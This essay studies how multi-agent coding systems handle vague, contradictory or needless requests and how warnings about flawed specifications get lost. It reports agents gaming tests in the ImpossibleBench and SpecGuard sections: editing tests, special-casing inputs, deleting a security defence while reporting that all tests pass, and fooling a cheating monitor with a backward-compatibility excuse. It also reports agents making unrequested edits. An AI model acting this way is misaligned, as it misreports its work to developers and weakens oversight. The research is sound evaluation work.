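An accurate report doesn't help much if the subagents did the wrong job, and delegation can hide the root model's guesses about what the job was. Suppose a developer asks for old orders to be archived but doesn't say what counts as old. If the root model guesses one year and tells a subagent to archive orders older than that, the subagent receives the guess as part of a complete instruction and has no reason to question it.

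### Four kinds of bad request

Some requests leave out something the developer knows. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) describes a task that calls for a warning when a program uses an outdated interface, but the task doesn't give the version number or the form of the message. The paper counts vague wording separately, such as an instruction to handle part of a version number "appropriately" when there are several consistent ways to do it.

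Other requests contradict themselves or the project around them. In another HiL-Bench task, one requirement is to show only the strongest confidence rating for each security vulnerability, and another is to keep every rating that applies. The refund test is another example, since it conflicts with the written policy.

An impossible request is one that no code could satisfy. For example, a developer might ask for a page that emails customers their current passwords when the site stores only hashes, which are scrambled versions designed to be irreversible. Dropping one requirement would fix a contradictory request, but this developer needs a different goal, such as a page for resetting passwords.

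Requests for needless work are the hardest kind to spot from the wording, because the request itself may be clear. A bug report can describe a crash that a colleague fixed last week, or duplicate a report that someone else is already handling. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2013 study for the claim that duplicates can make up to 49% of bug reports. Work can also be needless because it falls outside what the developer wanted. The grading rules in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) include the line "A critique is not a work order." If a developer asks why a function is slow, the agent should explain and let the developer decide whether to rewrite it.

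### What the root model can notice before it delegates

Few of these problems are visible in the request alone. Trinh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 database tasks with deliberate gaps and a tool for asking a simulated person about them. The model identified 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it had just the request. The drop was smallest for contradictions, because both halves were often in the request. The researchers designed the gaps to be found through exploration, so the model would probably identify more than 11% in everyday requests. Still, a root model clearly needs to open some files before it judges a task.

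The root model also needs to push back early. *Failure as a Process* (2026) found that in failed runs by command-line coding agents, the decisive error came at a median of step 7. The agent then typically had one more step to recover, but visible signs of failure didn't appear until about ten steps after the error.

Some tools have a planning stage for this. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026) describes OpenDev, an open-source coding agent whose plan mode offers only read-only tools, so the agent can explore the project but can't act on a wrong guess by editing files. OpenDev can also critique its own reasoning before it acts, and the user can assign a different model to that step, which may reduce the shared errors discussed earlier.

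Another option is to have a subagent criticise the plan. *MadAgents* (Plehn, Schiller and Schmal, 2026) describes a system that helps physicists run software for simulating particle collisions. The root model clarifies ambiguous requests, a planner breaks complex ones into steps, and a reviewer judges the plan before the work starts. In the paper's installation example, the reviewer accepted a seven-step plan. The workers see only the root model's instructions, but the reviewer also sees the user's messages. In the archiving example, a reviewer would need to see those messages to notice that "more than a year old" came from the root model and not from the developer.

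Planning won't expose every flaw, since some appear only once a subagent is at work.

### Five possible responses

The root model has five main responses to a doubtful request. They are listed here roughly in order of what they cost the user:

1. **Look the answer up.** This costs the developer only some waiting time, so it should come first whenever the repository might hold the answer. In the refund case, the message attached to the change that added the test might explain why it uses day 45.
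2. **Proceed on a stated assumption.** The root model picks the likeliest reading, does the work and tells the developer what it assumed. This suits choices that are easy to check and reverse, such as the name of a new file.
3. **Ask.** A question is right when the repository can't settle the matter and a wrong guess would be expensive. The refund conflict qualifies if the project's history doesn't explain it.
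4. **Propose a smaller task.** If a developer wants twelve reports and the definition of one is missing, the root model can offer to build the other eleven. The developer has to consider a new proposal and gets less than they asked for.
5. **Decline.** This is right when the request is impossible or there is nothing to do. If the root model has misjudged the request, the developer gets no work at all and has to argue for it.

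The order is only approximate. Declining to fix a bug that is already fixed has almost no downside for the developer, provided the root model is right and reports what it found.

*Unlocking Model Potentials Through Adaptive Multi-Agent Scaffolding for Efficient Issue Resolution* (2026) describes a system that decides whether to look something up before starting work, based on how well a bug report describes the problem. If the description is good, one agent starts on the fix while another prepares tests. If it is poor, an explorer first searches the repository to resolve the ambiguity.

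Whether the root model should push back also depends on what it is unsure about. Suri, Mathur and colleagues, in *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents*, separate uncertainty about what the user wants from uncertainty in the model's own predictions. The user can usually resolve the first kind. If the root model merely doesn't know how a function behaves, it should read the code or run it.

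### When a question is worth the interruption

Let q be the chance that the root model's best guess is wrong, W the cost of the wrong work that would follow, and A the cost of interrupting the developer. Guessing silently costs qW on average and asking costs A, so the root model should ask when

q > A / W

The threshold for asking the developer a question has the same form as the threshold for showing a finding. If a question takes five minutes of the developer's time and a wrong guess wastes two hours, the root model should ask whenever its guess has more than about a 4% chance of being wrong.

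However, a stated assumption is often better than either. It takes a little time to read, but the developer can catch a mistake in the report instead of discovering it weeks later. Suppose reading the assumption takes half a minute and correcting a wrong one takes 20 minutes, compared with 120 minutes for a silent guess. The average costs, in minutes of the developer's time, are then:

| Chance that the guess is wrong | Silent guess | Stated assumption | Question |
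|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.2 | 0.7 | 5 |
| 10% | 12 | 2.5 | 5 |
| 40% | 48 | 8.5 | 5 |

With these numbers, asking becomes the best option once the chance of error passes 22.5%. The threshold is much lower for irreversible actions. If the subagent will delete customer records, reading about the assumption afterwards doesn't help. A wrong assumption then wastes the full 120 minutes, so the root model should ask once the chance of error passes about 4%.

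The calculation assumes that the developer answers promptly and knows the answer. If a reply would take three hours, A is larger, though subagents can meanwhile work on parts of the job that don't depend on the answer.

Agents don't seem to weigh the stakes in this way. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji and colleagues (2026) gave agents underspecified instructions for operating software systems. The agents overstepped at least one boundary on their actions in 55.8% to 67.8% of runs. Cues that an action could cause widespread damage barely reduced their willingness to act, although a higher W should make an agent more willing to ask.

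### Experiments with incomplete requests

Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Ambig-SWE*, measured how much it helps when coding agents ask the user questions. They had GPT-4o shorten the 500 software issues in SWE-bench Verified, removing much of the detail. Six models then worked in three settings: with the full issue, with the shortened issue and no chance to ask questions, and with the shortened issue and instructions that required them to question a simulated user who had the full text.

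All six models solved significantly more of the shortened issues when they asked questions, with a relative improvement of up to 74%. Claude Sonnet 4 did best, reaching 89% of its success rate with full issues. But no model recovered everything the shortening had removed.

In a second experiment, each model received either a full or a shortened issue and chose whether to ask. In each cell, the first figure is the share of full issues on which the model asked needlessly, and the second is the share of shortened issues on which it failed to ask.

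| Model | Told it may ask if anything is unclear | Told that asking is critical to success |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8%; 44% | 3%; 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0%; 81% | 36%; 10% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 46%; 57% | 93%; 6% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 0%; 100% | 0%; 100% |

Stronger encouragement to ask questions mostly led Sonnet 3.5 and Llama to miss fewer necessary questions but ask more needless ones. Only Sonnet 4 improved on both counts, and Qwen never asked a question. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the rates are weak evidence about current models.

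The study also supports looking things up before asking the user. Sonnet 4 averaged about four questions per issue and Qwen about six, yet they obtained nearly the same amount of information. The Sonnet models explored the code before asking, while Qwen asked immediately, including about details it could have found in the code. The six models got file locations from the user in 9% to 31% of issues.

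*Ask or Assume* (2026), by Edwards and Schuster, tested whether a separate agent should look for missing information. One agent monitors the work for signs that the request is incomplete, and another navigates the repository and writes the code. On an underspecified version of SWE-bench Verified, this pair solved 69.4% of the issues with Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with 61.2% for a single agent that could also ask questions. *When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* (2026), a blog post on the study, reports that an agent that couldn't ask solved 54.8% and one that had the full issues solved 70.4%.

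The post's figures also allow a rough estimate of how much of the user's time the improvement took. The pair asked about 68.8% of the issues, with an average of 3.06 questions on each of those. If the test used all 500 issues, the pair asked about 1,050 questions and solved 73 more issues than the silent agent, or about 14 questions for each extra solved issue. At two minutes per question, the developer would spend nearly half an hour per extra solved issue, which is worthwhile only if a failed fix would take up more time than that.

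The pair seems to have chosen fairly well when not to ask. It solved 76.9% of the issues it didn't ask about, and the agent that couldn't ask solved 77.6% of them. With Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model, the same design also reached 69.4% overall, but it asked more than 3.5 times as many questions.

According to the post, the pair also asked most of its questions in the early and middle stages of the work, while the single agent asked 43.9% of its questions late, when it had probably committed to a solution. A model that is writing code may be slow to question the request. If so, the root model should have a separate subagent question it.

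HiL-Bench is a harder test with newer models. Each of its 300 tasks contains three to five gaps, and human annotators chose gaps whose answers an agent could neither find nor reasonably guess. On the software tasks, this is how often each model succeeded in at least one of three attempts:

| Model | With full information | When it had to ask | Share of gaps it resolved by asking |
|---|---|---|---|
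| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% |

The success rates are low partly because a model has to resolve every gap to pass. A model with an independent one-in-three chance of resolving each of four gaps would resolve all four only once in 81 attempts on average. The last column is therefore a better measure of how well the models noticed what was missing, and the results there are still poor.

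A model that notices a problem doesn't always report it. Opus 4.6 was the only model tested that stated that a task was infeasible. But in 45% of what Trinh and colleagues classed as alignment failures, it recognised in its reasoning that it was stuck and submitted its work anyway.

*HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up on finished coding tools, found that agents seldom used the tools' built-in ways to ask questions. In some cases, the tool strongly discouraged or prevented questions once implementation had begun. Firmer instructions and an extra question tool raised Codex's success rate with GPT-5.5 from 7% to 53%. Claude Code's success rate with Opus 4.7 rose from 3% to 15% at best.

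The instructions that worked best for Codex are a poor model for ordinary use. They told the agent that it would fail if it didn't ask, and that even an answer implied by the code was not good enough. In HiL-Bench every task has gaps that the code can't fill, so distrusting the code helps. The benchmark contains no fully specified requests, so it can't measure how often such an agent would ask a developer unnecessary questions.

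### When the right change is no change

Gloaguen and colleagues tested whether agents make the opposite mistake of doing work that nobody needs. They took 200 issues from SWE-bench Verified, applied the correct fix to each, and then gave agents the original bug report. The right response was to leave the program's code unchanged, though agents could still add tests or edit documentation. Five models edited the working code in 35% to 65% of cases.

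The wording of the task had a large effect. The table shows how often two of the models correctly left the code alone.

| Instruction | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| The bug report alone | 65.0% | 60.5% |
| Edit the codebase to address the report | 56.5% | 36.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it | 65.5% | 47.5% |
| Reproduce the bug; if it is absent, say so and change nothing | 80.5% | 88.5% |

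Reproducing the bug didn't help by itself. Sonnet 4.6 realised the bug was gone about equally often under the last two instructions, in 79.5% and 81.0% of runs. It was much more likely to act on that knowledge when the instruction made leaving the code alone an acceptable result.

If the root model turns a bug report into the task "edit the code to fix this", it recreates the situation in the second row of the table, and the implementer may change working code even after finding nothing wrong. The root model should tell the implementer that "no change needed" is an acceptable answer.

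Permission to abstain can also make a model more likely to leave real bugs unfixed. Gloaguen and colleagues also applied *incorrect* fixes to 150 issues, so that the bugs were still present. Given only the report, Sonnet 4.6 wrongly left the code alone in 70.7% of cases, and permission to abstain raised this to 81.3%. Its repair success rate fell only from 8.7% to 6.0%, well within the margin of error. The greater danger is probably that a developer will read that the bug is gone and close the report.

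Users can also prompt needless work by complaining about code that works. In *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (2026), agents made unnecessary edits after 56% to 80% of mistaken complaints, depending on the model. The paper proposes that, before answering, the agent record which requirements it has tested. It can then ask the user for a concrete failing case instead of rewriting code that passes. This lowered the rate of unnecessary edits to between 23% and 50%. In a separate small test, agents using one version of the method still made the necessary revisions after all 11 valid bug reports.

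### How often agents ask in practice

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on 500,000 interactive Claude Code sessions. Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks, it also stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it. Cosmic, a software vendor, reports that on the most complex tasks Claude asked a question in 16.4% of turns and users interrupted in 7.1%.

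Only some of these stops concern the request itself. Anthropic's most common reasons for Claude stopping were:

- offering a choice between approaches (35%)
- gathering diagnostic information or test results (21%)
- clarifying a vague or incomplete request (13%)
- requesting missing credentials or access (12%)
- getting approval before an action (11%)

The list has no separate category for telling the user that a request is contradictory, impossible or unnecessary. Some of the choices may contain such objections, but these objections don't appear to be a common reason for stopping.

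Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32% of interruptions). Claude might have prevented some of these by asking a question earlier, but the study can't show whether it asked at the right moments. Anthropic acknowledges that some of the questions may have been unnecessary and that features such as plan mode may have affected the results. Claude also did the classifying, and privacy rules kept the researchers from inspecting the underlying sessions.

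### The case against pushback

Every question takes some of the user's attention, which a gatekeeper is supposed to save. In HiL-Bench's software tasks, between 26% and 57% of the models' questions addressed a real gap. The rest would have interrupted someone for little benefit, though some may have been reasonable questions that the annotators hadn't anticipated. A developer who faces many pointless questions may start answering without thinking, much as Garg expected to approve subagents without reading.

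The experiments also understate the drawbacks of asking, because a simulated user replies at once, never gets annoyed and can see the full issue. Vijayvargiya and colleagues concede that their simulated user may be more cooperative than real people. They also found that one model, DeepSeek-V2, often asked about implementation details that a user was unlikely to know.

Some users don't want the agent to ask them questions. When Plehn and colleagues had MadAgents install its software, they told it to use its best judgment and not ask about dependencies. They also gave it the exact installation folder so it wouldn't stop to ask permission. Experienced Claude Code users are more likely than new users to let the agent run without approving each action, but they also interrupt it more, in around 9% of turns compared with 5%. They may prefer to step in when they see a problem, which works as long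 as someone is watching the agent.

A root model can also mistake a legitimate choice for an error. The developer in the refund example might want the special case for a demonstration tomorrow and plan to delete it afterwards. That is poor practice, but it is the developer's decision. The root model can mention the risk in a sentence and then do as asked.

Developers also often know more than they write down. The developer in the refund example may already know that the returns period has changed. That gives the root model a good reason not to decline the request, and an even better reason not to "correct" the test to match the old policy. It is a weaker reason not to ask, because a developer who knows the answer can give it in one line.

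## Why do warnings about a flawed specification get filtered out?

Questions at the start won't catch every flaw in a specification. In *SpecGuard*, Biyani and Dvijotham (2026) altered the tests of 349 SWE-bench tasks to require wrong behaviour, and asked GPT-5.6 Sol to spot the problem before anyone wrote code. The model could inspect the issue, the repository and the tests, and its verdict was the majority of five judgments. It still judged 39.8% of the altered tasks sound.

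Some of these flaws are very hard to spot by reading the issue and the test. One issue was about stacking matrices, but the altered test expected a wrong number from multiplying them. The issue never mentions multiplication, so it doesn't contradict the test. In 51 of the 349 tasks, the altered test concerned behaviour that the issue didn't specify. An agent would probably discover such an error only when correct code failed the test.

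The subagents are therefore often the first to encounter a flaw. In the refund example, the warning that the test contradicts the policy can disappear at four points before it reaches the developer.

### The subagent works around the flaw

The implementer has the first chance to report the conflict. If it instead makes the test pass with its special case for one order number and reports only the pass, the root model has no warning to filter.

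Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, measured how often agents take this kind of shortcut. They had Claude Sonnet 4 change the tests in SWE-bench Verified and in LiveCodeBench, a set of programming puzzles, so that no correct solution could pass. In the "one-off" version, a single expected value is wrong, so a test might require 5 where the right answer is 4. In the "conflicting" version, the tests require both 4 and 5 for the same input. They removed any altered SWE-bench task whose tests still passed with the original human fix or the unchanged program. That left 349 tasks in each version, plus 103 puzzles that they didn't check this way.

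The agents could read and edit the tests, and could submit up to ten times with feedback on what had failed. They had instructions not to modify the tests, and to stop if they found one that was flawed or didn't match the intended behaviour. Zhong and colleagues therefore count every pass as cheating.

GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones. Claude Opus 4.1 passed about half of the conflicting ones. Cheating was much rarer on the one-off puzzles, where GPT-5 cheated 2.9% of the time. Some agents edited the tests, and others special-cased the tested input, as the refund implementer does. A few used more elaborate methods. For example, GPT-5 once wrote a value that counted as equal to any text, so that two contradictory checks would both pass.

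GPT-5 cheated on 92% of the conflicting puzzles under a loose prompt and on 1% when told to stop and explain any flawed test. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, stricter wording only lowered its cheating rate from 66% to 54%.

These rates don't describe ordinary work, because every task was impossible and the models date from 2025 or earlier. Biyani and Dvijotham give a cheating rate of 81% for the newer GPT-5.6 Sol but don't say how it was measured. Training also affects how often a model cheats. When Khursheed, Morris and Roger (*It's Just a Small Weapon*, 2026) trained OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b in coding environments that rewarded cheating, its cheating rate on the altered puzzles rose from 3% to 38%. None of these rates measures how many agents mentioned the conflict in their final message.

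A silent workaround can do damage. Biyani and Dvijotham describe a task that required an agent to keep a defence against session fixation, an attack in which someone takes over a user's login by planting a known session identifier. When an altered test conflicted with the defence, the agent deleted the line that provided it and reported that all tests passed.

A subagent may also stay silent because it has persuaded itself that nothing is wrong. *Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) describes a task that required an agent to repair the failed fields of a record and preserve the good ones. The agent first considered a design that did this, then chose one that could overwrite good fields, describing it in its reasoning as "arguably not 'preserving', but likely acceptable".

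Wang and Zhang stopped agents just before they wrote code and asked where they had decided to treat a requirement differently from what the task stated. They presented the question as coming from the task's maintainers, who might revise the description, so the agent answered as an adviser. GPT-5.6-Luna reported such doubtful choices in 61 of 113 tasks, and DeepSeek V4 Flash in 105. The agents usually reinterpreted or narrowed a requirement, but 13 of Luna's 90 reported choices and 23 of DeepSeek's 227 rested on a perceived conflict between two requirements, which a developer would probably have wanted to hear about.

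After reconsidering its choices, Luna solved 49.6% of the tasks, up from 43.4% for the unmodified agent. When it was asked the same question without the adviser role, the rate was again 43.4%. The difference is only seven tasks in a single run, so chance may explain part of it. Still, it fits the idea that an agent working as a developer doesn't treat a choice it has already accepted as something to report.

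### The report has no place for an objection

Even if the implementer notices that the test contradicts the policy, it has to volunteer that information when the root model asked only for a list of changed files and the test results.

The reviewer has a similar problem if every finding must include a file, a line and a suggested fix, because it can't determine whether the test or the policy file needs fixing.

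ImpossibleBench provides some evidence that agents will object to a flawed test when they have a way to do so. In the main SWE-bench experiment, the prompt told agents to stop if a test was flawed, but the surrounding program sent each failed submission back for another attempt. Zhong and colleagues then let the agents submit the text `flag_for_human_intervention`, which ended the run. On the conflicting tasks, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9%, and that of OpenAI's o3 fell from 49% to 12%. Performance on the unaltered tasks dropped only slightly.

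The effect on Claude Opus 4.1 was much smaller, so a model won't necessarily use a reporting channel when it has one. The option gave the agents a way out of the loop as well as a way to report the problem, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

Models may also have had little practice at volunteering information. Yan writes that subagents of Devin, Cognition's coding agent, did not by default send messages to their manager that were meant for the rest of the team, because their training had never required it. Cognition had to work on this specifically. He says it is still an open problem how a subagent can report a discovery that should change what the others are doing. In the shop, for example, one subagent might learn that the returns period is now 60 days while another is writing customer emails that promise 30.

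### The root model drops the objection as out of scope

Even if the reviewer raises the objection, the root model can remove it for sensible reasons. Cognition's April 2026 account of Devin and Devin Review shows how this could happen.

Devin Review, a separate agent, looks for problems in the code Devin writes. According to Yan, it catches an average of two bugs per pull request, even when Devin wrote the code. He classes roughly 58% of these bugs as severe, including logic errors, missing edge cases and security vulnerabilities. The two agents often go through several rounds, with new bugs in each, and have resolved most of them by the time a person opens the pull request.

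Cognition found that having a second agent review the coding agent's work is most effective when the two share no context beforehand. The coding agent's context may be full after hours of work, while the reviewer starts with only the change and looks up whatever else it needs.

The reviewer also starts without the specification, so it has to work out from the code what the change is meant to do. Yan thinks this lets it question things the coding agent overlooked because the user's instructions were mistaken. His example is a user who tells the agent to implement an insecure pattern.

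Devin then filters the reviewer's findings based on the user's instructions and earlier decisions. Yan considers this key to preventing endless loops, disobedience to the user and work the user didn't ask for. He says current models make reasonable judgment calls at this step with some dedicated prompting.

The reviewer's clean context helps it see that an instruction is mistaken, partly because it never received that instruction, but Devin then judges the reviewer's finding by the same instruction. If the refund developer were using Devin, the instruction would be to make the test pass. An objection to the test would go against that instruction and concern a policy file that nobody mentioned, and acting on it could start another round between the two agents. A filter built for Yan's purposes could easily remove the objection.

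The root model still has good reasons to filter what subagents report. A reviewer that hasn't seen the user's instructions will also object to things the user chose on purpose. If the user has explained that a special case in the code is for a demonstration tomorrow, the root model should drop the reviewer's complaint about it. An agent that acted on every finding might undo what the user had asked for, or expand a two-line fix until it was too large to review.

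The blog post *Agents Write My Code. Agents Review It. I Referee* describes the problem from a programmer's perspective. The programmer has a group of agents look for faults in every change from different angles, and has to dismiss their false alarms. No agent can know what the company never documented, such as an agreement in a chat thread to leave a module alone until after a release.

When a reviewer's finding contradicts what the user asked for, the root model can't tell from the finding alone whether the reviewer is misinformed or the instruction is mistaken. The instruction can resolve this only if it shows that the user had already considered the point. For example, "Use the old encryption method, because our partner's system supports nothing else" answers the objection that the old method is weak, but the same instruction without the reason doesn't. Nothing in the refund conversation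 suggests that the developer has compared the test with the policy, so the root model has no reason to treat the objection as answered.

Yan doesn't say that Devin discards every objection to its instructions, and he mentions interesting exchanges between the two agents and people. But it's hard to judge how well the filter works. Cognition sells both products and supplied the figures. Yan doesn't explain who decided that a bug was real or severe, or compare the results with those of a reviewer that shares the coding agent's context. He also doesn't say how many findings Devin rejects, or how many of those were about the user's instructions.

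### The warning is in the report, but nobody reads it

The root model may pass on the objection and still fail to alert the developer. Suppose its final message starts by saying that the refund test passes, then lists the changed files and ends with several notes. The fourth note reads "test expects a refund on day 45; policy file mentions 30 days". The note is accurate, but the developer has already read that the test passes, which implies that the job is done, and nothing in the note indicates that the developer needs to make a decision.

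Few people seem to have measured how often developers miss such notes. The programmer in *Agents Write My Code. Agents Review It. I Referee* hasn't read a full change line by line in weeks, and steps into a review discussion only where a human has left a comment. This is a sensible way to save attention, because human comments often reflect knowledge that the agents lack, but the programmer would miss an objection that only an agent had raised. The programmer also checks at the end whether each change fits the company's unwritten context, and might catch the refund conflict then if they remembered the returns policy.

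The wording of a warning can also make it look like a design decision. One ImpossibleBench task was to make Django, a web framework, stop using outdated names for two database settings. The altered test expected the outdated name to take precedence when both the old and new names were present. Claude Opus 4.1 followed the test and explained that it was maintaining backward compatibility. Claude Opus 4, which was checking the transcript for cheating, accepted this explanation, even though its instructions listed backward compatibility as an excuse that agents might use.

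Across all the SWE-bench tasks, Opus 4 caught 57% to 65% of the cheating and Claude Sonnet 4 caught 42% to 50%. Both could read the full transcript, whereas a developer usually gets only the final message.

### What repeated failures reveal

Subagents' failures can indicate that the specification is wrong even if none of them writes a warning. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because o3 had not solved them consistently over 64 independent runs. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious flaws in the tests or description of about 82 of the 138 (59.4%).

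In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests accepted only one way of writing the solution. For example, the tests for a change to the Python tool pylint import a function named `get_annotation`, which isn't in the description, so a correct solution that uses any other name fails with an import error. In 18.8%, the tests checked for things that weren't in the description. The description of a problem from the mathematics library SymPy covers one bug, but its tests come from a change that fixed three. Models often fixed the described bug and failed the tests for the other two. The remaining 5.1% had other flaws.

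OpenAI had already tried to remove such flaws when it created the benchmark in 2024. Three experts independently reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems, and OpenAI kept 500. OpenAI could tell from the failures which problems were worth a closer look.

The audit can't show how strongly failure suggests that a problem is flawed, because OpenAI didn't audit the problems that o3 solved reliably. If those problems were flawed just as often, failure wouldn't be evidence of a flaw. That seems unlikely, since a test that rejects correct code should make most attempts fail. But a model may pass a faulty test if it saw the solution in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in at least one case its reasoning drew on knowledge of a later release of the software.

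In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI again used failures to audit a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. An automated filter read the tasks, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 of 731 tasks. Human engineers judged 249 of these to be broken, while a separate review by agents, with a researcher making the final decision, put the number at 200. Some had a prompt that contradicted the tests, as in the refund example. OpenAI withdrew its earlier recommendation of the benchmark.

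Failures can also help repair a specification. *TestSuiteBench* (2026) had agents write code and tests from a draft specification, then attributed each failure to either the agent's work or the draft. An agent corrected the draft, and the cycle repeated until fewer than 5% of the generated tests' failures traced back to the draft.

### How much three failures should change the root model's mind

A root model can reason in a similar way. Suppose a second test requires the function to refuse a refund on day 40. No ordinary returns period can satisfy both this test and the one for day 45, so an implementer that avoids special cases will keep failing.

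At first, the root model has no evidence about whether a particular task's specification is flawed. Suppose 10 out of 100 tasks have a flawed specification, and an attempt fails 90% of the time when the specification is flawed and 30% of the time when it is sound. Three independent attempts would all fail on about 7.3 of the 10 flawed tasks (0.9³ = 72.9%) and about 2.4 of the 90 sound ones (0.3³ = 2.7%). After three failures, the probability that the specification is flawed has therefore risen from 10% to about 75% (7.3/9.7).

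Each failed attempt triples the odds that the specification is flawed, because failure is three times as likely when it is. As with repeated reviews, this holds only if the attempts are independent, and every copy of a model may fail at a difficult task for the same reason even when the specification is sound. The table's last column assumes that all the attempts share a single outcome half the time, which gives a correlation of 0.5 between any two of them.

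| Failures so far | Chance of a flaw if attempts are independent | Chance of a flaw if correlation is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10% |
| One | 25% | 25% |
| Two | 50% | 33% |
| Three | 75% | 36% |

Even 36% is more than three times the starting figure, and high enough to justify checking the tests before trying again. If three different solutions all fail the day-45 test, that test is more suspect than if each solution fails a different one.

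### How retries and summaries destroy the evidence

The root model may be the only participant that can count the failures. If it starts a new implementer with a clean context after each failure, every implementer treats its attempt as the first, so a failure looks like its own mistake rather than a flaw in the specification.

Suppose three implementers fail and a fourth adds the special case. The root model reports that the test passes and doesn't mention the earlier attempts. Under the same assumptions as before, and if the attempts are independent, there is a 30% chance that the specification is flawed after three failures and a pass. A developer who hears only about the pass, and assumes it came on the first attempt, would put the chance below 2%.

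Retries also make a workaround more likely. In ImpossibleBench, allowing several submissions instead of one raised the average cheating rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks from 33% to 38%. It also raised the success rate on unaltered tasks from 80% to 83%, so developers have a good reason to allow retries. The models in OpenAI's audit couldn't tailor their code to the tests because they couldn't see them, so most of the failures remained in the results. A coding agent that can see the tests may keep trying until it turns a failure into a pass.

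Merging reports loses evidence in a different way. If three implementers work in parallel and all fail, the root model may combine their reports into one line, "the refund test still fails". A reader would count that as one failure and put the chance of a flaw at 25% instead of 75%. Removing duplicate objections has the same effect. Three reviewers may separately question the day-45 test, but the developer sees a single comment with no sign that three agents raised it.

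When subagents disagree, the root model may side with the majority. *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (2025) describes a system in which three specialist agents discussed a question about a brain scan. The radiology agent correctly identified enlarged ventricles, the brain's fluid-filled spaces, while the cardiology and internal medicine agents called them normal. The coordinating agent noted the disagreement and acknowledged that imaging expertise was relevant, but chose the majority's answer without rechecking the scan.

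*Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a similar problem in a debate about how to repair a technical fault. The majority, who were non-technical analysts, favoured the wrong plan, while a minority of software engineers favoured the correct one. The moderator could drift towards the majority's plan even when it had started out strongly opposed to it. If five implementers report that the refund test passes and one reviewer reports that the test is wrong, counting votes would favour the implementers, even if none of them had opened the policy file.

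## Which designs bring those warnings to the user without the noise?

The warning about the refund test can be lost in the implementer's work, the reviewer's report, the root model's filter or the developer's hurried reading. Most remedies protect it at only one or two of these points, and few come with measurements.

### Letting a subagent stop and ask

A subagent normally works until it finishes or runs out of steps. Feng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Agentic Orchestration*, describe POrchestra, a system in which a subagent can pause at any point and send the root model a message with three parts:

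- **Status:** what the subagent has done and where it is stuck.
- **Request:** the change it wants, such as a different task, more context, another tool or more steps.
- **Evidence:** the tool output that supports the request.

The root model can then stop the subagent or revise its assignment. If it revises the assignment, the subagent resumes with its memory intact. In one example, a subagent had to find the 2020 population of Greenland that Wikipedia listed on 1 January 2021. Its search tools returned only newer figures, so it asked for access to old versions of the page. The root model gave it a tool for running code and explained how to query Wikipedia's page history, and the subagent found the figure.

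To test the mechanism, Feng and colleagues took tools away from subagents at random moments. With POrchestra, 92% of cases recovered, after a mean delay of 1.67 steps. They compared this with polling, where the root model checks in every 5, 10 or 20 steps, and with fixed triggers, where it steps in only when a subagent finishes or hits an error. More frequent polling made recovery faster and more frequent but cost more. On complete tasks, it could also disrupt the subagents' work and lower success. Fixed triggers often missed problems that raised no explicit error.

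A missing tool is unusually obvious, though. In the Greenland example, the subagent's tools worked but kept returning figures for the wrong year. It made 26 searches and page requests before asking for help, and the default budget was only 30 steps. A flawed specification is more like the Greenland example, because the subagent can always try one more thing.

The gains on complete tasks also depend heavily on the kind of task. GAIA2 simulates applications such as email and calendars, with new messages arriving while the agent works. The table compares POrchestra with the best of seven other systems, using three models as subagents.

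| Subagent model | GAIA2: POrchestra | GAIA2: best other system | SWE-bench Verified: POrchestra | SWE-bench Verified: best other system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 47.7% | 39.8% | 71% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 53.9% | 46.9% | 77% | 76% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 55.5% | 44.5% | 79% | 78% |

Feng and colleagues used 128 GAIA2 tasks and 100 SWE-bench issues, so POrchestra led by 10, 9 and 14 tasks on GAIA2 and by a single issue each time on SWE-bench. The SWE-bench lead could easily be chance, and the GAIA2 results are also less certain than they look. One group of 32 GAIA2 tasks tests whether an agent adapts when the requirements change, which is the closest match to a faulty specification. On those tasks, POrchestra led by 6, 1 and 3.

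One likely reason for the small gain on SWE-bench is that an issue doesn't change while the agent is working on it. The instructions may also matter, since Feng and colleagues told the coding subagents to deal with ordinary test failures themselves before requesting a revision. That prevents many pointless requests, but an implementer following it would probably try to fix the failing refund test rather than request a revision.

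More importantly, the requests go to the root model, not the user. In the SWE-bench version, the root model can delegate, revise or submit, but it cannot ask a person anything. If the refund implementer paused to report that the test contradicts the policy, the root model would have to choose between them itself. With POrchestra, a subagent's warning can reach the root model earlier, but the root model can still withhold it from the developer.

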